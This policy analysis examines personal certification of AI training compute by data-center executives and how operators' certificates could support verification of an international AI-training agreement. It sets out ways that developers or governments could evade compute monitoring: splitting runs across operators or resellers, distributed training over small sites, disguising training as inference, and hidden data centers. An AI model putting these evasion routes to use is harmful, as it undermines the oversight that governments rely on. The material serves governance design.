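The narrowest standard is actual knowledge, under which signers are liable only if they knew the statement was false. US export rules also count awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge. Carlson and Huneke explain in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)* that this wording targets wilful blindness, and that the practical question is what the person really thought was happening. American anti-bribery law has used the same test since 1988, mostly against companies whose agents paid the bribes.

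Recklessness is broader. The False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for government money, defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act's Knowledge Requirement*. Shearman's *Supreme Court Clarifies Scienter Standard For False Claims Act Liability* describes reckless people as those who are conscious of a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" that their claims are false and submit them anyway. Statutes don't define these levels of risk numerically, but an executive who thought there was a one-in-three chance that the customer was training might be reckless without being aware of a high probability. The Act wouldn't normally cover a compute certificate, because the operator isn't asking the government for money, but a legislature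 could borrow its definition.

Carlson and Huneke describe ordinary administrative enforcement of export controls as strict liability, under which the signer's beliefs don't matter. The 2024 cloud proposal seems to have been similar. In AGORA's copy, the ban on false certifications doesn't mention knowledge. Any violation could bring a civil penalty, so an operator could have been fined for an honest mistake, but the criminal penalties applied only to wilful violations.

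Legislatures can also hold signers to what a reasonable person in their position would have known. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to its definition of knowledge, but the definition that Carlson and Huneke quoted twenty years later still had the old wording.

The choice between the signer's own beliefs and those of a reasonable person matters when the rules are ambiguous, as the rules for counting training compute are. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023) concerned pharmacies accused of misreporting their "usual and customary" prices to Medicare and Medicaid. The Court accepted that the phrase might be ambiguous but held that this alone didn't clear the pharmacies, because knowledge under the False Claims Act depends on what the defendants themselves believed. If a certification law copied that approach, an executive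 who privately thought that a customer had crossed the threshold couldn't avoid liability by finding a reading of the guidelines under which it hadn't.

### A customer whose power use looks like training

Suppose the operator's meters show that the scientific-computing customer draws power steadily for weeks, with a swing about once a second. That pattern suggests training but doesn't prove it. The executive nevertheless certifies without qualification that the customer trained no model, which a careful lawyer wouldn't allow, and the customer did in fact train one. The table shows the executive's likely personal liability, depending on what happened before the signature.

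| Before the signature | Actual knowledge required | High probability is enough | Recklessness is enough | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meters recorded the pattern, but nobody looked | Not liable | Probably not | Perhaps | Liable |
| An engineer noticed the pattern and told nobody | Not liable | Probably not | Perhaps | Liable |
| The engineer warned the executive, who asked no questions | Probably not | Perhaps | Probably | Liable |
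| The executive had told staff to ignore customers' power use | Probably not | Perhaps | Probably | Liable |
| The executive investigated and believed a plausible lie | Not liable | Probably not | Probably not | Liable |

The company may face greater legal risk than the executive. BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance for exporters warns that a firm can be liable for what one employee knows, so what the engineer noticed could count against the operator even if the executive who signed never heard about it. The guidance also says that a policy of avoiding bad information doesn't protect a company and usually makes its position worse.

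The power pattern alone would probably not be enough to show awareness of a high probability. Carlson and Huneke cite a bribery case, *United States v. Kozeny*, in which several circumstances together pointed to such awareness. The defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in the country and that privatizations there were especially prone to it. He had also seen reports that his business partner was corrupt, and he put shell companies between them. An operator would be in a comparable position if the customer also employed no scientists, refused to name its simulation software and paid through a company formed the month before.

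Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that BIS has been putting more weight on the full definition of knowledge, and it lists personal liability among the risks. Under the November 2026 export rule, a data center's failure to supply customer information can itself create a presumption that its chip supplier had knowledge.

The meter readings and the customer's description may also both be accurate. Many scientists now train neural networks to forecast weather or predict the shapes of proteins, and a laboratory doing so could sincerely describe its work as scientific computing. The operator should therefore ask customers whether they will train a model and how large it will be, instead of asking them to choose a category.

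### The Sarbanes-Oxley model

The best-known American precedent for making executives sign personally is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. It requires two separate certifications.

Section 302, in the U.S. Code (2010), requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. They also accept responsibility for internal controls, the procedures meant to bring important information to them. They must have evaluated those controls within the previous 90 days, told the auditors about serious weaknesses, and disclosed any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

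Section 906 also requires the same two officers to state in writing that the report fully complies with the reporting law and "fairly presents, in all material respects" the company's financial condition. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. If the officer certifies it wilfully, the maximums are $5 million and 20 years. Under Section 304, if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, the two officers must repay any bonuses they received and any profits they made from selling its shares in the 12 months after it first published the faulty figures.

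The part about controls would transfer well to operators. An executive could certify that every rental above a set size reaches a named senior officer, that the company tested this in the past 90 days, and that it told the authority about any failures. Requiring the top officers to sign would also stop a company from giving the job to somebody junior, which the "Primary Contact" rule in the 2024 cloud proposal would have allowed.

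The rest applies imperfectly to operators, because a finance chief certifies the company's own accounts. The controls in section 302 cover the company "and its consolidated subsidiaries" and depend on information from people inside them. A finance chief can open any ledger, demand an explanation and dismiss an accountant who lies. Outside auditors examine the same accounts against detailed accounting standards, and section 303 forbids officers to mislead them. An operator's executive who certified a customer's training would be vouching for another company's work, with no right to inspect its records unless the contract gave one, and no auditor to catch mistakes.

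An operator could certify how it estimated a customer's compute and state its assumptions, leaving the customer to answer for what it did. Finance chiefs do something similar when they certify accounts that include money owed by customers, some of whom won't pay. The finance chief certifies that the company has estimated those losses fairly, not that the customers are solvent.

Prosecutors can find it hard to prove what a signer knew, even when the facts are inside the signer's own company. Richard Scrushy, who ran the American hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried on Sarbanes-Oxley certification charges. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although former finance chiefs of the company had pleaded guilty and testified against him. An operator's executive could claim ignorance more plausibly than Scrushy, since the facts would be in the customer's files.

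### Statements from staff, resellers and customers

An executive who signs for a large operator relies on other people for nearly everything, so it makes sense to get their statements in writing. The head of billing could confirm the chips and hours billed, the head of compliance the checks on customers, and the engineer in charge of power the readings and any unexplained alarms. These statements are useful mainly because each person has to answer a specific question, so an engineer who had noticed an unusual pattern and told nobody would have to either mention it or lie.

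BIS's guidance lets an exporter accept what its customer says, and repeat it in official documents, unless something suspicious comes to the exporter's attention or a rule expressly requires more. The guidance calls suspicious circumstances "red flags", such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. For an operator, the equivalent would be a two-person weather consultancy renting 20,000 H100s.

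Once there is a red flag, the firm has to ask about it and then reconsider everything it knows. If the doubt remains, it should decline the transaction or give BIS the information and wait. BIS says that this guidance doesn't change or interpret its regulations, so a court might not accept it as a defence. The guidance also concerns exports rather than compute certificates, but it is still a reasonable model. The operator with the puzzling meters could rely on the declaration until somebody noticed the power pattern. It would then have to ask for the name of the simulation software, the schedule of jobs and perhaps some published results, such as forecasts, which a weather service should easily be able to provide.

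Resellers' statements deserve more suspicion, because a reseller that reports a customer loses that customer's business, and it may only be repeating what the customer said. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider that doubted a foreign reseller's reporting would have had to request written confirmation with supporting evidence. The evidence matters more than the confirmation because the provider can check it. For example, a reseller could show which machines it assigned to which customer, and the provider could compare those assignments with its own logs.

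A statement from an independent inspector would be stronger than either. The January 2026 Federal Register rule on H200 exports already relies on independent laboratories to vouch for the chips, and BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time. A similar firm could inspect a customer's training records and send the operator a short signed conclusion. The customer would keep its secrets from an operator that might be a competitor, and the executive could truthfully certify having received the conclusion. No established group of firms does this for training runs yet, and the customer would probably pay for the inspection, as companies pay their own auditors.

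### What personal liability would probably change

American law has never required operators to certify their customers' AI training, so it is largely conjecture how personal liability would affect operators. Some comparisons can inform the guess.

Penalties can make companies file reports. Egan and Heim recount that banks reported far more large cash transactions after the Bank of Boston was fined in 1985. But the bank, not its executives, paid the fine, and the rise in reports doesn't show that banks checked their customers better. In anti-bribery law, Carlson and Huneke say that the high-probability standard pushed bribery to the top of international companies' risk lists. Their claim is plausible, though they advise companies on such risks for a living.

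Of certification's benefits, better evidence depends least on anyone's motives. An executive at risk of prison would want proof of what the staff had checked, and an investigator could use it later. Keeping it would cost little. Two power readings a second from one building come to about 15.6 million over 90 days, which would fit on a memory stick.

Personal liability could also lead executives to collect less information, because where an offence depends on knowledge, the easiest way to avoid liability is not to know. BIS tells firms not to cut off information that reaches them "in the normal course of business", but that doesn't require an operator whose meters record every fifteen minutes to buy faster ones. A certification law would therefore need to specify which measurements operators must take and how long they must keep them.

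The most worrying predicted harm is that operators would refuse risky customers. The company would earn the revenue from a doubtful customer, but the executive would risk prosecution and so might refuse. This would hardly affect the largest developers, because few operators would turn away contracts worth billions. It could hurt a foreign university or a new company with an unusual workload and a short history. Some of those customers would go to less careful operators, and the authority would learn less about them. Strict criminal liability would make this much worse, because even a thorough investigation wouldn't protect the executive.

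Operators might also report every oddity to protect themselves. If the duty covered a dozen customers, officials could read all the reports. A low threshold for coverage and a broad definition of suspicion would produce many more, making the few important ones easier to miss. This is a guess based on operators' incentives, and whether important reports were missed would probably depend on how many customers the duty covered.

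Formulaic wording is close to certain, since section 906 prescribes most of what an officer has to write. This isn't necessarily a fault, because when every operator signs the same specific sentences, officials can compare them and notice when an executive crosses one out. Vague sentences are the danger, because a company can sign "we maintain appropriate procedures" without checking anything.

The penalties could depend on the kind of statement. Executives could face criminal charges for lying about their own records or about what their staff had found, and companies could pay civil fines for careless arithmetic errors, with a short period to correct them, as in the 2024 proposal. The customer would certify its own compliance, since it knows what it trained.

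## What would operators' certificates add to an international AI agreement?

If governments agreed to limit AI training, operators' certificates would be most useful for finding undeclared runs on rented computers. They would add little when a developer trains on its own machines, and almost nothing when a government has ordered the operator to hide the run.

No such agreement exists, but several groups have worked out how governments might check compliance with one. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), governments would have to confirm that declared uses of large-scale computing match the declarations and that there are no undeclared uses. To rule out undeclared uses, they would have to account for the data centers they know about and look for hidden ones. Operators' certificates would mainly help with the known data centers.

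### Comparing declarations with certificates

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 operations. Developers must declare every run above 10^25 to an international authority, and operators must certify the maximum possible compute of every customer above the same level.

When a developer declares a training run on rented machines, the authority can compare the declared names, sites, dates and chip counts with the operator's certificate. It can also divide the declared number of operations by the maximum the operator certified, which would reveal a large understatement but not a modest one.

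Some of the gap between the two figures will have an innocent cause. Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that training software often repeats calculations to save memory. A developer might therefore report 10^25 operations for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest developer could give the same explanation for work it had left out of its report.

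Operators' certificates could help the authority find developers who declare nothing, which it could not do by checking declarations alone. It could list every customer the operators had named, cross off those whose declarations accounted for their chips, and question the rest. If operators named 40 customers and the authority crossed off 12, it would have 28 left to investigate, most of whom would probably be running chatbots or simulations.

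An operator's certificate adds almost nothing when a developer owns its machines, because the same company would write both documents. The authority would then need records from someone else, such as the chip supplier or the electricity company.

Certificates from other operators could still help by elimination. If suppliers' records show how many chips they sold, and operators account for the chips they rent out, the remaining chips should be at sites their owners have declared, and the authority could search for any that were missing. However, many chips may be missing already. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Running at 40 percent of peak performance, even 100,000 H100s could complete three training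 runs of 10^26 operations in 90 days.

There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of AI computing that developers rent, so it is hard to say how much computing each case covers. Two of the three largest sites in Epoch AI's directory are rented, but three sites are a small sample, and Google trains its Gemini models on its own machines. The share can also change quickly. Google could rent a group of chips to Anthropic one month and use them for Gemini the next, so the authority would need dated records for each site.

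### What the treaty proposals ask of operators

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* comes closest to making operators independent witnesses. In the system it describes, a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the computing provider checks the notification before granting access to the chips. The Board considers this technically feasible but warns that developers could defeat checks on chip location by renting data centers in other countries. A certificate that names the customer would help, because a chip's location doesn't show who is using it.

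The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop development of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking). In this draft, by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that enforced much lower thresholds than current laws set.

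| Operations | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps these figures. Under them, the ban would cover a run the size of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3's, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. The draft estimates that 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 operations in less than three hours.

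The draft puts most duties on governments, not on data-center operators. Each government would have to make sure that any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s was in a declared facility. It would have to send the coalition's technical body a register of those chips, with their locations and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Operators might have to declare the work their chips were doing, but this is one of six suggested ways to monitor a site. The others include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. The draft requires one kind of certificate, for destroyed chips.

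The agreement could also give operators more customers to certify, because owners of small clusters might have to move them into larger monitored data centers and use them remotely as colocation tenants.

Scher and Thiergart want operators to keep a registry of what every chip did. Inspectors could check it by repeating small parts of a declared training run in a data center that both sides trust, using the developer's data, settings and saved copies of the model. They estimate this method would take one to five years to develop. On rented machines, the customer holds the information needed to repeat the run, so the operator would need the customer's help to keep such a registry.

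The operator would then show that its chips had too little unexplained time for a banned run, a method called "compute accounting". For example, an operator with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours to account for over 90 days. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 47 million chip-hours at 60 percent of peak speed with 16-bit numbers. If customers never exceed that speed, the operator can rule out such a run by explaining 78 percent of its chip-hours. To rule out a run of 10^24 operations, it would have to explain 99.8 percent.

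An operator that met the 78 percent standard might still have 40 million unexplained chip-hours. Five such operators would have 200 million between them, enough for four training runs of 10^26 operations. The authority would therefore have to check each operator and also add up the unexplained chip-hours across all of them.

This literature mostly doesn't treat the operator as independent of the developer. Scher and Thiergart use "data center operator" for whoever is responsible for the site, which may be the company doing the training. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a "Prover" state that tries to show it has complied and a "Verifier" that examines the evidence. An operator would normally be on the Prover's side. Harack and colleagues propose that governments install special verification hardware in data centers and run sensitive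 checks in a facility both sides have inspected, so that the checks don't depend on the operator's word.

These proposals resemble one another partly because some of the same people worked on them. Aaron Scher co-wrote the MIRI draft, the 2024 report with Thiergart and the report by Harack and colleagues, and he took part in the UN Board's expert roundtable. Robert Trager also took part in the roundtable, and he co-wrote the report by Harack and colleagues and *Governing Through the Cloud*. Agreement among the proposals is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four separate teams would be.

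### A run split between two operators

A customer who rents from two operators can have a maximum possible compute below 10^26 operations at each but above it in total. For example, 10,000 H100s rented from each for 90 days could perform about 7.7 × 10^25 16-bit operations per operator and 1.5 × 10^26 together.

The customer probably hasn't broken the limit, because 20,000 chips are unlikely to reach 10^26 in that time. At 40 percent of peak, the customer would need to rent from a third operator to reach 10^26. The split also fails if operators calculate the maximum from the chip's 8-bit speed, as Erben and colleagues recommend, because each operator would then calculate 1.5 × 10^26 and report the customer.

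A customer can split a run without advanced technology. It could rent 20,000 chips from one operator for 45 days, save the half-trained model, and continue on 20,000 chips at the other. Each operator would calculate the same 7.7 × 10^25 operations, and the chips at the two sites would never have to communicate. Training one model on two simultaneous rentals is harder because the sites must exchange updates.

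One remedy is to require operators to report customers at a threshold below the legal limit. The table shows how many operators a customer would need to hide a run of 10^26 operations, assuming the run used 16-bit numbers, reached 40 percent of peak performance and finished in 90 days.

| Maximum compute at which operators must report | H100s that reach it in 90 days | Operators needed to avoid every report |
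|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 13,000 | 3 |
| 10^25 | 1,300 | About 25 |
| 10^24 | 130 | About 250 |

Heim and colleagues thought a customer would need more than ten providers to evade a threshold, and that finding that many with enough capacity would be a "formidable challenge". They expected evasion to become harder as training runs grew. But at the lowest reporting level in the table, a customer with 130 chips could be a university department.

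A lower reporting level is most useful if the authority pools the records and adds up each customer's total. The certificates would need to use the same customer identifier and calculation method, and to give exact dates, because a rolling 90-day total could miss a run that lasted longer. Laws that restrict sending business records abroad would also hinder the pooling, although a treaty could authorize the exchange.

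Pooling operators' certificates fails if the customer uses two names. Tracing ownership would connect two subsidiaries of one company, but might not connect two start-ups with different shareholders that trained the model under contract for somebody else. Operators could ask each customer who it was working for and what other computers it was using for the same model. A customer might lie, but investigators could then pursue the false statement, and the authority could compare what the customer told different operators.

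The best of these remedies is probably to pool records, with a reporting level of around 10^25 and ownership checks for customers near the limit. Most of the benefit would come from combining the figures, which an authority could do with unsigned reports. The signature would matter mainly if an operator was tempted to leave a customer out.

Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2025 study arguing that governments can detect split training runs, but point out that detection depends on each host recognizing training on its own chips. If a customer can disguise training as ordinary chatbot traffic at both operators, the authority will know that the customer has 20,000 chips but may believe an innocent explanation.

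### Resellers and countries outside the agreement

Resellers can make operators' certificates misleading about the size of customers. If a reseller rents 20,000 chips and divides them among 100 small companies, the operator's certificate will list the reseller as one very large customer. A developer that rents through four resellers will appear in the certificates as four customers of ordinary size.

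The authority could handle both cases by requiring resellers to certify their own customers and comparing the resellers' totals with the operators'. For example, if an operator supplied a reseller with 43 million chip-hours, the reseller's certificates should account for all 43 million, including idle time. A reseller that accounted for only 30 million would have to explain the rest. Comparing totals wouldn't expose a false customer name, but it would prevent a reseller from simply omitting a customer.

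Operators in countries outside the agreement wouldn't have to certify anything. If a customer rented 10,000 chips in a member country and 10,000 in a non-member country, the authority would see only half of its computing. Under the MIRI draft, member countries would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. Customers from non-member countries could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor the work. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban such rentals if necessary.

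The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could make an agreement work without every country joining if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing. This is plausible for new chips, since an operator outside the agreement would have to accept the coalition's conditions or go without. Under its November 2026 export rule, the United States already uses the supply of chips to get information from foreign data centers. The argument is weaker for chips that non-members already own, which can keep working for years.

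### Training spread over distant sites

Splitting one training run among many sites used to be impractical because chips normally exchange corrections at every step. A family of methods called DiLoCo lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their copies. They communicate much less often, so they can use ordinary internet connections.

Researchers have taken the possibility of splitting a training run across data centers more seriously each year. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart worried that data centers with about 5,000 chips each could jointly complete a large run. Harack and colleagues made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training over many sites would lose very little efficiency, and concluded that governments would have to monitor small data centers too.

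*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that DiLoCo-based training could exceed 10^25 operations with no more than 16 H100-equivalents at each site and less than 40 megabits a second of traffic, which is slower than many home internet connections.

At 40 percent of peak, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. A training run of 10^25 operations would therefore need 50 such sites for a year, and a run of 10^26 would need 500. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the chips would cost $25 million for the smaller run and $250 million for the larger one. Any efficiency lost to the distance between sites would add to the cost.

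A 16-chip rental would fall below every reporting level in the table above, so certificates would miss this customer. Monitoring internet traffic probably wouldn't find the customer either, because nearly all traffic is encrypted and customers can route it through intermediaries to hide the connection between sites. The 2026 paper also dismisses limits on internet speed, because there are too many broadband customers to audit. It concludes that the problem appears "to favor evaders" but calls for more research.

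This is a serious problem for the MIRI draft, which doesn't require governments to monitor clusters of up to 16 H100s. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", so a run spread over many sites would still be illegal, but somebody would have to notice it. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, using 8-bit numbers at half of peak speed. Eight such clusters would take three months, and their chips would cost about $4 million. The draft tries to slow progress in distributed training by restricting research on it, but anyone who wants to break the agreement can already use published methods.

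Sampling chips could work better than certifying customers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a scheme in which software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of its work, and inspectors examine snapshots from a sample of chips. The paper includes a proof that spreading a banned run over more chips can't reduce the chance of detection, because the run takes the same total chip time and so leaves the same number of snapshots. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so the scheme would need a nearly complete register of chips, including those in small clusters.

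A customer who spread a run over 500 sites would also have to find the sites, pay for them without attracting attention, and keep the machines working. A large company with many employees might struggle to keep this secret, while an intelligence agency would have more experience with secrecy.

### When the government controls the operator

A certificate deters lying only if the signer expects to be punished for it. Suppose a state-owned cloud company certifies that a military laboratory used 20,000 H100s for 90 days to run a chatbot, when the laboratory used them to train a model. If the government ordered the false statement, its prosecutors won't pursue the executive who signed it. The executive might be in more danger for refusing to sign. Harack and colleagues warn that states can't be relied on to report even very important events, and cite the Soviet Union's attempt to keep the Chernobyl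 meltdown secret.

The false certificate would still commit the government to a specific account. If inspectors later found 30,000 chips at the site, or evidence of training, the government would have trouble calling the difference a misunderstanding. But other governments couldn't treat the certificate as evidence of compliance. A file of signed certificates might even do harm if it made them less willing to ask for an inspection.

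At a known site, other governments would need measurements that the operator couldn't alter. Rahman and Tajdari consider a hardware operator harder to monitor than a cloud customer, which controls only its own software. Scher and Thiergart doubt that outside measurements such as power use would be enough, because a state could accept 20 percent slower training to make it look like ordinary use of a finished model.

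Recent experiments give some support to that worry. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector at first caught 30 to 74 percent of training disguised as a light form of fine-tuning diluted with other work, and 48 to 88 percent after they hardened it against disguises. The detector performed worse on an unfamiliar disguise than on an unfamiliar model, which is discouraging because a government would presumably invent its own disguise.

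Inspectors could improve their chances of detecting violations by reading the code once. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector confirm that the chips are running a finished model, record the chips' power use and network traffic, and compare later readings with that record. The operator would have to show the code again whenever it made a major change.

They also suggest dividing the chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The chips could still answer users' text questions, but ordinary large-scale training would be too slow. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart estimated that the method would take less than a year to prepare. However, if sites with 16 chips can train together over less than 40 megabits a second, the outside connections would have to be much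 slower than researchers once thought necessary.

The MIRI draft is harsher: if the technical body can't get enough assurance about a group of chips, the government must turn them off and let inspectors or instruments confirm that they stay off. This gives a government a reason to cooperate, because it loses the use of the chips while the doubt remains. It is also the rule a government would be least likely to accept for its military or intelligence agencies.

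A secret site will have no certificate to check, so the evidence has to come from outside the operator. How hard the site is to find depends mainly on its size. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with about 10,000 H100s from their buildings, heat and electricity supply. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They suggest inspecting every aluminum smelter, since smelters use enough electricity to hide a large data center.

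A government could try to stay below that size by using 33 secret sites with 1,000 H100s each, which could complete 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40 percent of peak. Each site would draw about one megawatt before cooling, which is far less conspicuous than a single site drawing more than 30 megawatts.

Thirty-three sites would also employ many more people who could reveal the secret. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international verification at every size from 16 to 100,000 chips. This is their judgment, and it may be too optimistic for countries where a whistleblower would face prison or worse. They also propose interviewing technicians and data-center staff and tracing chip sales.

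The usual response to a suspicious site would be a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit at another government's request. In the MIRI draft, a council with only the United States and China as its first members would approve these inspections. The article that creates the council requires both members to agree on every "proactive" decision. Read on its own, that article would let either country block an inspection of its own secret site. The other country would still have its satellites and spies, and could treat a refusal as a reason to leave the agreement.

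Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-center computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree more about verification built into hardware. The most optimistic experts it cites expected production at scale to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

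Certificates could be more useful in the meantime. Scher and colleagues describe a possible early stage in which the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly reports on the locations and capacities of data centers, and notify each other before major training runs. Operators could certify the figures for rented sites, and each government could check the largest ones by satellite. Neither government would have to admit foreign inspectors at that stage, but the arrangement would offer little protection if either government ordered its operators to lie.
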